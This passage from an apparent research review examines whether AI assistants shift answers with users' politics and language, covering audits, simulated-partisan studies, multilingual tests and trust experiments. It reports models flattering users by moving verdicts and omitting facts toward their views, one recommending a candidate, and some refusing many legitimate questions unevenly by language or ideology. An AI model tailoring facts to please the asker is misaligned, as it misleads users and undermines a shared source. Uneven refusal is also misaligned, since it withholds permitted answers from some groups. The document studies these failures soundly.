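Var(*C*) = E[Var(*C* | *s*)] + Var(E[*C* | *s*])

The first term is how much the answers vary when the prompt stays fixed, which is the noise floor. The second is how much the average answer moves from one prompt to another. The same idea works for comparing two audiences:

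1. Choose contested questions of fact, of value and of both, along with some factual questions whose answers are known. Write down in advance what each change should do to the answer.
2. Ask each question many times in fresh conversations with no information about the user, and record how often pairs of answers differ in substance. This gives the noise floor for the plain question.
3. Change one thing at a time, such as the user's party, the wording or the language. When testing opinions, include a version that attributes the opinion to a third party. Repeat each version as often as the plain question.
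4. Give the answers, with any clues about the user removed, to judges from both sides of the issue. Have them record the facts, confidence, evidence and verdict separately from the tone.
5. For each pair of audiences, work out how often their answers differ from each other, and subtract the average rate at which answers to the same audience differ.
6. Check accuracy and Brier scores on the questions with known answers. Count refusals and empty answers, and see whether the assistant changes its mind when the user supplies good new evidence.

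Suppose an assistant says the tariffs have been good for the country in 70% of its answers to Republicans and 30% of its answers to Democrats. A Republican's answer and a Democrat's answer will then differ 58% of the time. But two answers to the same person would differ 42% of the time, so the audience accounts for 16 of those 58 points. If the rate were 50% for both parties, answers would differ half the time both between and within audiences, and the difference attributed to the audience would correctly be zero.

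Comparing only verdicts can mislead, because a weakly held answer flips more easily than a firm one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* argues that counting changed answers confuses how far a claim moves a model with how confident the model was to begin with. If a claim lowers one model's confidence from 55% to 45%, its verdict reverses. An equal shift in log odds would lower another model's confidence from 95% to about 93% without changing its verdict. Testers should therefore ask for a probability wherever the question allows one.

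A test of whether an assistant is consistent across audiences also needs a large sample. It needs about 400 answers per audience to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two audiences on a single question. A test with 20 answers per audience could detect the 40-point gap in the tariff example but would usually miss a ten-point one, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the assistant is consistent.

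## How much answers change with the user's politics

Just before the 2026 midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran the best field test so far and found that ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly toward the user's own party. Researchers who simulated partisan users found much larger shifts. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in how the model learned the user's politics and what the researchers counted.

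### The Princeton audit

Between October 31 and November 3, the Princeton team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each participant's own account. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the administration's record or local election news. Others were requests for voting advice, such as which Texas Senate candidate to choose if the cost of living matters most.

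The extension sent ChatGPT each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). They received the four answers together in random order and were not told which ones had used memory.

Repeating each question shows how much the answers vary when the setting stays the same. Suppose a participant's two answers without memory score 0 and −0.5, and the two with memory score −1 and −1.5. Comparing just one answer of each kind could give a difference of 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. The four possible comparisons average 1 point, but two answers under the same setting also differ by 0.5, so memory accounts for only the other 0.5.

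Across the whole audit, answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. This figure measures the size of the difference but not its direction, and a remembered job or hobby could add to it as easily as remembered politics. The team therefore also measured how far answers moved toward the participant's political side, which averaged 0.10 standard deviations.

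The judges found that ChatGPT made outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized, and it changed most on questions about news. In a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, the Center for Information Technology Policy reported no substantial differences in tone or sources, although answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

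In two examples, memory moved the answer toward the user's party, but it made one answer less balanced and the other more balanced. When a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race, the judges rated the answer 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. When a Republican who cared most about prescription drug costs asked about Ohio's race, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it.

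If answers to Democrats and answers to Republicans each move 0.10 standard deviations in opposite directions, they end up about 0.2 standard deviations apart. If slant scores follow a bell curve, an answer to a Republican would then be more favorable to Republicans than an answer to a Democrat 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the user's politics made no difference.

A small average shift can also come from a few large changes. The shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points. ChatGPT could have produced it by moving every answer a little, or by moving one answer in 36 by three points, as in Michigan, and leaving the rest unchanged. These two patterns would affect voters very differently.

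The estimate is also imprecise. The Princeton team reports that the shift toward the user's side is significant at the 5% level. A result that barely passed that test would be compatible with a true shift anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.2. The team calls the analysis preliminary and warns that the numbers may change as it refines its methods and data.

The audit may understate the total effect of who is asking. ChatGPT still has the user's name and approximate location when memory is off, so the comparison measures only the effect of memory and misses any tailoring based on those details. Every participant also sent questions that political scientists had chosen, whereas people normally use their own words, which may reveal their politics. Participants could hide parts of an answer before sharing it, and the most personal parts may have been the most tailored.

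### Simulated partisans in longer conversations

*AI Pandering* (2026) describes much stronger tailoring. In this study, language models played users with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but a chatbot could infer it from the views they expressed. The chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of conversations.

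The models also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same factual claims. Differences in confidence matter more to a fact-checker than differences in warmth, because they change what a user learns about the claim. According to *AI Pandering*, the tailoring appeared early in a conversation and was strongest with extreme and confrontational users. Some replies also encouraged users to act on their views in the real world.

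The range of 60% to 90% is the share of conversations in which a chatbot moved toward the user, and it doesn't measure how far the chatbot moved. A chatbot whose position drifted at random would move toward the user about half the time, so 60% is a modest tilt and 90% a very strong one. On the bell-curve assumption, the Princeton shift is roughly equivalent to an answer with memory being closer to the user's side than an answer without it about 53% of the time, or slightly more if repeated answers to one question vary less than answers in general. The two studies still disagree, but the gap is smaller than it looks from the figures 0.10 and 90%.

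The rates in *AI Pandering* are close to those in Vishwarupe and colleagues' stress test, where users kept insisting on an opinion without giving new reasons. Few people do that when they look up a candidate's position.

An earlier experiment with simulated users found that memory in the consumer version of ChatGPT could be uneven. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, opened new accounts and tried to give them Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination. Repeating statements of these opinions up to ten times left nothing in memory. ChatGPT saved the Democratic persona's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion, and it did not save the Republican persona's view on guns after eleven messages in favor of gun rights.

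Once the opinions were in place, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican persona's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic persona's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Custom instructions had much the same effect as memory. Eight questions are too few to measure the size of the effect, and ChatGPT's memory now draws on old conversations much more freely than it did then. But the experiment suggests that real users might see only small shifts partly because their stored history may contain little about politics.

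### When the model is told the user's politics

Other researchers tell the model where the user stands politically instead of leaving it to infer this. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) did this with 21 models and 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The models rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, first with no information about the user, then with the user described as left-wing, and then as right-wing. The researchers combined the 47,376 ratings into an index from −4 (fully left) to +4 (fully right).

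When given no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models agreed more with the left, and Grok 4.1 agreed more with the right. When the description of the user's politics changed, all the models shifted their answers toward the user's views, and most switched to agreeing more with the right when the user was right-wing. The models differed much more in how far they shifted than in where they started, so a test of their default politics would have missed the largest difference between them. Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano were among those that shifted furthest, while Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2 shifted comparatively little. Model size did not explain the difference.

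The models' answers changed most on the economy and public security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Developers may have trained the models to be more careful about institutions, but Soares and colleagues did not test this. They also note that most models' answers changed more for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, possibly because of how the statements were written.

La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reported the study for FAPESP, the São Paulo research foundation that funded it. The report describes the responses as factually correct but slanted by omission. Agreement ratings show that a model's verdict depends on the user, which is a serious enough failure for a shared source. They cannot show omission, because a number on a five-point scale contains no facts, and they leave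 open what a full answer would contain. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, told La Banca that users can ask for a neutral analysis with arguments for and against.

### Loaded words and declared ideology

A user's politics can also reach the model through the wording of a question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared how wording, premises and user biographies affected the answers of ten models. They covered ten topics, including immigration, abortion and gun control, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The models gave multiple-choice and written answers, and the researchers placed each answer on a five-point scale of political stance.

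Researchers tested the effect of wording by asking the same question with different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing only the contested term moved the average stance by 0.74 points toward the side that usually uses that term. It reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of question pairs for the seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

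Premises had a larger effect. The model's stance differed by an average of 1.14 points between questions that opened with opposing premises, such as pressure on public services or immigrants' contribution to economic growth. This is weaker evidence of audience dependence, because a different premise partly changes the question, and a good answer should respond to it. Swapping contested terms is closer to a change of wording alone, although calling immigrants "illegal" also makes a claim that calling them "undocumented" does not.

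Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the question fixed and added biographies describing the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education. Stating that the user was liberal or conservative changed the answers of every model they could analyze. The gap between answers to liberals and conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open-weight models. Race, gender, age and education had little effect, so in these tests the models mostly responded to users' stated politics and rarely inferred politics from demographics.

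Refusals complicate the comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the biography prompts. Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59%, even after retries, and failed more often when the user was conservative. The researchers left it out of this part of the analysis. A model that answers one group but refuses another is inconsistent across audiences, even if the answers it gives are identical.

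### Labels and opinions

People often reveal both a political identity and an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two using 450 policy dilemmas and 13 models. For each dilemma, the models commented on a short news item with evidence for both sides. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion about the news item, both, or neither. The groups, such as "Progressive Left" and "Committed Conservatives", came from a Pew classification of American voters. Three AI judges scored each comment from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

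The table gives the gap between each model's rightward and leftward shifts for some of the models at the extremes.

| Model | Gap from the group description | Gap from the stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means it moved away from the opinion it had just read. Across the 13 models, those that responded most to group descriptions tended to respond least to opinions (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would therefore make Kimi look resistant to its users' influence. When the prompt included both a group and an opinion, the total shift was well below the sum of the separate shifts.

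The judges also found that comments left out one side's facts or arguments 9% of the time when the model knew nothing about the user, 20% when it had the group description, 28% when it had the opinion, and 39% when it had both. These omissions resemble the hypothetical tariff answers in which every sentence is true but the selection misleads. The figures for prompts with both are less certain because the judges agreed less with one another about those comments. In a check of 100 of them, the judges' scores for political stance matched human ratings only moderately well.

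These large group effects are compatible with the small demographic effects in *Framing the Narrative*, because Fu and colleagues used descriptions that stated the group's political leaning as well as its typical age and race. Their "identity" is therefore closer to a declared ideology. The instructions also asked the model for an opinion and told it that it was writing for a user with this background, which some models may have treated as a request to tailor the answer. The experiment therefore shows how far models can tailor an answer when given a user's profile, which may be much further than they go by default.

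### The 2024 election

Researchers had already seen milder versions of these effects during the 2024 presidential campaign. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November. They wrote 573 basic questions and varied them in 22 ways, for instance by adding "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the project collected more than 16 million responses.

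The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists using cosine distance, which is based on the angle between them. Texts with the same meaning should score close to 0. Answers to users with different stated identities were about 0.08 apart on average. This number does not directly measure political slant, because a change of topic can produce the same distance as a change of slant. Answers also varied from day to day, even at the setting that should remove randomness. The researchers used factual questions about election procedure as a rough baseline, and most models varied more than this when asked about candidates or the meaning of the election.

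When asked about the healthcare debate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began its answer to a Democrat with expanded access and affordability, then mentioned Medicare for All. It began its answer to a Republican with less government involvement, lower costs and consumer choice, then mentioned health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits. Both answers mentioned the Affordable Care Act, but only the answer to the Democrat described the other party's position. As in the Princeton audit, the slant came from what the answers emphasized.

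Cen told Kulp that it could be better for a model to start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation add detail. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard of chatbots' answers that MIT researchers built for the 2026 midterms. The Center for Information Technology Policy names that project as an example of audits that do not reflect how people use chatbots, because such audits typically query models through a programming interface, without the memory and other features of the consumer product.

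### Why the estimates differ

Three of the studies scored answers on a left-right scale, so their results can be expressed as the gap between the answers given to left-leaning and right-leaning users, divided by the length of the scale.

| Study | Who asked | What the model had to go on | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Information Technology Policy | Real users | Memory of past conversations | About 3% |
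| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, closed models | Simulated users | Declared ideology | 15% to 17% |
| Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, open-weight models | Simulated users | Declared ideology | 21% to 37% |
| Fu and colleagues | Simulated users | Description of a political group | 20% to 79% |

The Princeton figure is based on the assumption that Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved equally far. The comparison is also rough because judges may use the ends of one scale more freely than the ends of another. But the scales alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference between the first row and the rest.

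The strength of the political signal probably explains much of the difference. A declared ideology is always in the model's context, while a real user's memory might consist mostly of recipes and work emails. Suppose only a fifth of the Princeton participants had ever revealed their politics to ChatGPT, and the answers it gave the others did not shift at all. The average shift of 0.10 standard deviations would then mean an average shift of 0.5 for that fifth. Comparing participants with and without political material in their memories would test this explanation.

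How much answers change also depends on their format. A test that requires a rating from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" forces the model to take a position, while in a written answer about tariffs, ChatGPT can describe their effects instead. In *Framing the Narrative*, changing a contested term reversed the closed models' position in 7.3% of multiple-choice pairs and 1.2% of written ones. But opposing premises affected written answers more than multiple-choice answers in eight of the ten models.

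Consumer products add the company's own instructions and tools such as web search. Two users are less likely to get different accounts if their answers draw on the same news reports. But *AI Pandering* still found strong tailoring in ChatGPT and Grok, so these additions are not enough to prevent it. Users in that study kept talking and expressing their views, whereas the Princeton participants sent scripted questions. Each message in a conversation gives the model more evidence of the user's politics and another chance to agree.

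The studies also tested different models. The Princeton participants used the November 2026 version of ChatGPT, while several of the models whose answers changed most in the other studies were small or more than a year old. Answers from closed models also changed less than those from open-weight models in response to both wording and ideology. This could mean that newer commercial models tailor their answers less, but none of the studies tested the same model in every setting. The most useful missing experiment would record long political conversations between real users and a current product, with enough repetition to measure how much answers vary by chance.

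### How large a shift would matter

If an AI's answers to a plain factual question varied systematically with the user's politics, even a small difference would matter to people who rely on it as a common source. If only the emphasis varied, the size of the difference would matter more.

The echo rate from the washing machine example gives a rough measure of when a slant becomes serious. If the assistant is 80% accurate, its answers reveal more about the asker than the world once the echo rate passes 0.375. The Princeton shift would put 54% of Republicans' answers and 46% of Democrats' on the Republican side of the average, an echo rate of about 0.08. That is well below 0.375, and also below 0.17, the threshold when the assistant is right only 60% of the time. The conversations in *AI Pandering* correspond to echo rates of 0.2 to 0.8, if half of them would have moved toward the user by chance.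 Both conversions are only a guide, because they treat slant as if it were a verdict. They suggest that ChatGPT's answer to a single neutral question still depends mainly on the world, while its answers in a long argument with a partisan may not.

If politics affects answers as much as the Princeton team measured, two neighbors' answers would differ far more by chance than because of their politics. A Democrat's and a Republican's answers would fall on opposite sides of the average 50.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for two members of the same party. But over many questions, chance variation averages out and a steady slant remains. If each neighbor asked 25 questions and the random variation was independent, the Republican's average answer would be more favorable to Republicans than the Democrat's 76% of the time, up from 56% if each asked one question.

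The most serious problem for a common source would be a small average change that hides a few complete changes of verdict. If one answer in 36 moved by three points, as the Michigan answer did, a voter who asked about ten races would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one such answer. The voter could identify it only by asking again with memory off.

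## How much answers change with the language of the question

A voter who suspects that ChatGPT is tailoring its answers can turn memory off and ask again, but nobody can hide the language of a question. Language often divides audiences along national lines, which makes answers harder to compare. Two American neighbors can easily read each other's answers, but a Greek and a Turk who ask about islands in the Aegean would probably each need a translator. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues add in *Clash of Languages* (2026) that speakers of languages with little online text are the least able to compare their answers with those that English speakers get.

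### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements formed ten pairs, each with one pro-Russian and one pro-Ukrainian statement. In one pair, one statement attributed the 2022 invasion mainly to Russia's worries about its security, and the other mainly to an ambition to dominate Ukraine. Other pairs concerned sanctions, Western arms, Crimea and peace terms. Each model rated every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores.

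For each language, Chupilkin took the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements and subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The result could range from −100, for complete agreement with Ukraine's side, to +100, for complete agreement with Russia's.

| Language of the question | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
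| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models' answers favored Ukraine in every language, but by very different margins. The gap between answers in Ukrainian and Russian was about 13% of the scale, roughly four times the effect of ChatGPT's memory in the Princeton audit. It was close to the gap between declared liberals and conservatives that *Framing the Narrative* found in commercial models. The average across countries, based on their official languages, was −47.9. Most of the gap came from the answers in Ukrainian, which were 23 points from that average, while answers in Russian were only 3 points from it.

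The differences also resembled political divisions between countries. More Russia-leaning answers correlated with more favorable public views of Russia in 35 countries that Pew surveyed (0.57, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They also correlated with less support for Ukraine in United Nations votes across 183 countries (0.38) and with less aid to Ukraine, relative to the size of the economy, among 41 donors (0.71). The answers shared about a third of their variation with opinion, 15% with votes and half with aid (the squares of the correlations). Leaving out any one pair of statements hardly changed the pattern.

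Poor comprehension may explain part of it. A model that is weak in Sango may score both sides' statements near the middle, which moves the balance toward zero and makes the answers look friendlier to Russia. But Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian also have few speakers, and the answers for their countries were the most pro-Ukrainian after Ukraine's, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation. Chupilkin checked the translations only automatically, and an agreement score does not show which facts a full answer would have included.

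### The same referenda in four languages

Swiss referendums allow a test with better translations, because the government publishes its referendum booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler gave models the official summaries of 48 federal votes in each language and told them to answer yes or no. The table shows five of the eight models in the comparison.

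| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one of the 48 votes. In German, its answers matched the actual result on 47 of them, and Barmettler warns that it may have been reproducing outcomes from its training text. If so, its consistency is less impressive, because the outcome of a vote is the same in every language.

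At the other end of the table, Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so its 82% rests on about 28 answers and would fall to about 48% if every refusal counted as a no. Barmettler also dropped refusals before measuring consistency, which makes a high score easier to reach because fewer answers have to match. A model answering yes or no at random would give four matching answers on 12.5% of votes, but three matching answers on 25%. Mistral's consistency score of 50% may therefore be too high.

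The language of a question affected whether a citizen got an answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is missing from the comparison because it refused 98% of the German questions, but it refused 54% in Romansh. When Barmettler supplied longer texts, Grok refused 50% to 73% of questions in French but only 22% to 27% in German.

### Why other estimates differ

The largest reversals come from disputes in which each side has its own language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* tested seven models on seven such disputes in both languages, and the model switched sides in 18 of 49 cases (36.7%). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish. Each result was the majority among only three answers, so chance probably produced some of the reversals.

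*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal differences between models' answers in English, Chinese, Russian and French. Four models were given a neutral description of a historical event, such as the First Opium War, along with two countries' accounts of it. They could choose either account, or call both right or both wrong. Supplying the accounts may have weakened the effect of language, because the models had less need to draw on what they had learned in training. Some individual comparisons also shifted more than the averages did. GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account to the Chinese one 78.6% of the time in English and 57.1% in Chinese, but this comparison covered only 14 events, so the difference is just three events.

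Ordinary political questions produce smaller shifts. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language often moved small models' scores on the Political Compass Test by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point scale. Slovenian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French or German did, and the models' broad political positions did not change.

Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two argued sides. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. But language accounted for only about 7.5% of the total variation, while 88% occurred between prompts in the same language on the same topic, mostly because of their wording. Asking the same question once in each of two languages therefore reveals little about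 the effect of language. The measured position of the neutral passages can also shift because a model argues one side more forcefully in Thai than in English, even if the neutral passages are identical.

### Four possible causes and how to separate them

Answers may change with the language partly because the training text does, since documents in Turkish more often support Turkey. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched large public collections of web pages that developers use for training. They found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of the Chinese ones. State media from different countries describe the same events differently. In English-language articles, Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it.

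Researchers can test this explanation by changing the text that models are trained on or retrieve, and checking whether their answers change. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favorable to the Chinese government. In their own experiment, they changed the documents that four older models retrieved before answering questions about disputed territories. Retrieving a country's state media moved answers toward that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English and so aimed at foreigners. These experiments show that text can have this effect, but Chupilkin did not trace the answers about Ukraine to any particular documents.

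Translation could also explain the difference, since a translator may pick a stronger word than the original. The best check is a second, independent translation. If two Thai versions of a question differ as much as the Thai and English versions do, the language itself is not the cause. Amayuelas and colleagues had only one translation, but they compared near-synonyms within each language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language. Word choice could therefore explain a good part of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

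Refusals are easier to deal with, because researchers can report them as a separate outcome and then recalculate the results with every refusal counted first as a yes and then as a no. If a conclusion holds in both calculations, it does not depend on the refusals. Barmettler cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English. Any study that analyzed only the answers would leave out that difference.

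A model's answers may also change because it is bad at one of the languages. Researchers could test for this by asking factual questions with known answers, or by checking whether the model agrees with both a statement and its opposite. Mistral's Romansh results fit this explanation. Barmettler found no sign that models' answers in French and German followed the voting divide between French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland, although 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest link.

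The main language of a model's training can also matter more than the language of the question. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) asked a small Korean model about islets that South Korea and Japan both claim. Across questions in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, 12 of its 16 answers favored South Korea and one favored Japan. Someone who asked that model in several languages might mistake its consistency for impartiality.

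### Why this need not be sycophancy

A model asked in Greek which country is right about the Aegean may favor Greece only because the Greek text it learned from does. This differs from sycophancy, which requires an opinion to agree with, because the user has not given one and the model doesn't have to infer anything about them.

But language is also a clue to nationality. Kim and Kim asked models 70 questions about "your country", such as its name or dialing code. When the questions were in Japanese, GPT-4 gave the answer for Japan 57% of the time. A model would be sycophantic if it inferred from the language that a user was Greek and then said what it guessed a Greek would like to hear.

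To separate the two explanations, researchers could vary language and nationality independently. A user could ask in Greek and mention being a Turkish student of the language, or ask in English and mention being Greek. The training text would be the likelier cause if the answer changed with the language, whereas a change with nationality would mean the model was adapting to the user. Salnikov and colleagues ran a related test by telling models to answer as a Chinese patriot. In English, this raised GPT-4o-mini's preference for the Chinese account over the American one from 21% to 93%, a much larger change than switching languages had produced. But they told the model to play a role, which a user who mentions a nationality has not done.

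Training a model to ignore users' opinions would not help make its answers consistent across languages, because the plain question in Greek contains no opinion to ignore. Developers would have to train on the Greek and Turkish versions together and reward answers with the same substance in both languages.

### Does each language deserve its own framing?

Some differences between languages may be legitimate. A Korean speaker can reasonably expect an answer that draws on Korean history and sources, and a single worldwide answer might in practice be the one that dominates English-language websites. Chupilkin's correlations give this view some support, since the models' answers partly matched opinion in the countries concerned.

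A language's online text can be a poor guide to what its speakers think. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one model's developers filtered propaganda from their data, argues that Russian-language pages on some topics over-represent the state's view because the law suppresses other views. Many Russian speakers also live outside Russia, including in Ukraine. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the differences in answers between languages with measures of cultural values and found that the two matched no better than chance.

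Varying an answer by language is easiest to defend for a disputed place name. Koreans call one group of islets Dokdo and the Japanese call it Takeshima, so an assistant can use the familiar name in each language, as long as it mentions the other and does not treat the name as proof of ownership. But when the question is which name is correct, the answer should contain the same information in every language. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* asked whether "the Persian Gulf" is the right description of the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. The answer should tell both Persian and Arabic speakers that the name is disputed, who uses each version and why.

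The defense fails for casualty figures. Suppose one side's health ministry reports that an airstrike killed 40 people and the other side's army reports 12. An assistant that gives 40 in Arabic and 12 in Hebrew tells two publics different things about the same event. The sources may count differently, for instance by leaving out fighters or people who later died of their injuries. If so, readers of both languages need both figures and an explanation of what each includes. Chupilkin cites a 2025 study of this problem, which tested how the user's language affects ChatGPT's estimates of conflict deaths by comparing Arabic with Hebrew and Turkish with Kurdish.

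Blame is harder because it also depends on values, such as how to weigh a large country's security against its neighbor's right to choose alliances. People in different countries may tend toward different views on this, but an assistant cannot tell from someone's language which view they hold, so it has no basis for choosing one for them. It can explain more of the background, such as where the Donbas is, to readers who are unlikely to know it, and still give everyone the same events and competing arguments.

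Access to both sides' sources makes a model's answers more consistent across languages, but not necessarily more accurate. When Li and colleagues let models retrieve state media from all the countries that claimed a territory, the answers agreed more across languages than when the models retrieved only media from the country associated with the question's language. The answers also agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact.

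## Whether people trust consistent assistants or agreeable ones

An assistant that gave everyone the same accurate answers would still fail as a shared reference point if people refused to believe it. Trust is an attitude that users can hold mistakenly, while trustworthiness is a property of the assistant that depends on whether its answers are accurate, well calibrated, responsive to reasons and consistent. The argument for consistency is about trustworthiness, and which assistants people will actually trust is a separate question.

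Consistency alone probably won't win trust, because users see only their own conversations. They can tell whether an assistant agrees with them but not whether it tells other people the same thing.

Researchers measure trust either by asking people to rate an assistant or by checking whether people rely on it, such as whether they change a judgment after reading its answer. The two methods can give different results.

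### Evidence that agreement wins trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read an AI response that either sided with the poster or agreed with the other users. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

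Participants then rated the AI from 0 to 7 on ten qualities. Six, including truthfulness and integrity, made up a moral trust score, and the other four (dependability, capability, consistency and meticulousness) made up a performance trust score. The agreeing AI scored 6% higher on performance trust in the imagined disputes and 8% higher in the real ones. It scored 6% and 9% higher on moral trust. Participants also rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher in both experiments.

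One of the four performance items was "consistent", but participants couldn't know what the AI would have told the other person in the dispute, and it might well have told that person they were right too.

In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in which 801 people read AI-written responses labeled as coming from either a person or an AI. People trusted the responses less when they thought an AI had written them, but agreeing responses made them surer that they were in the right by about the same amount under either label.

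These experiments compare agreement to open disapproval. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral responses as approval. The results therefore don't show how much people would trust an assistant that explained both sides.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, some with a version told to affirm their views, and some with a version told to question those views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 with 1,019 people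 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants consistently preferred chatbots that agreed with them and chose to interact with them. They also saw these chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. If people judge bias by the distance from their own opinion, an assistant that tailors its answers to each user's views will seem fair to both Democrats and Republicans, while one that gives everyone the same answer will seem biased to at least one party. An inconsistent assistant could therefore have a better reputation for fairness than a consistent one, as long as nobody compared its answers.

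The third experiment, with 1,183 people, used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to separate two parts of agreement. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated or disagreed with it. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. An assistant might therefore acknowledge each user's concerns warmly while giving everyone the same facts. However, the finding about validation concerns enjoyment, and trust may respond differently.

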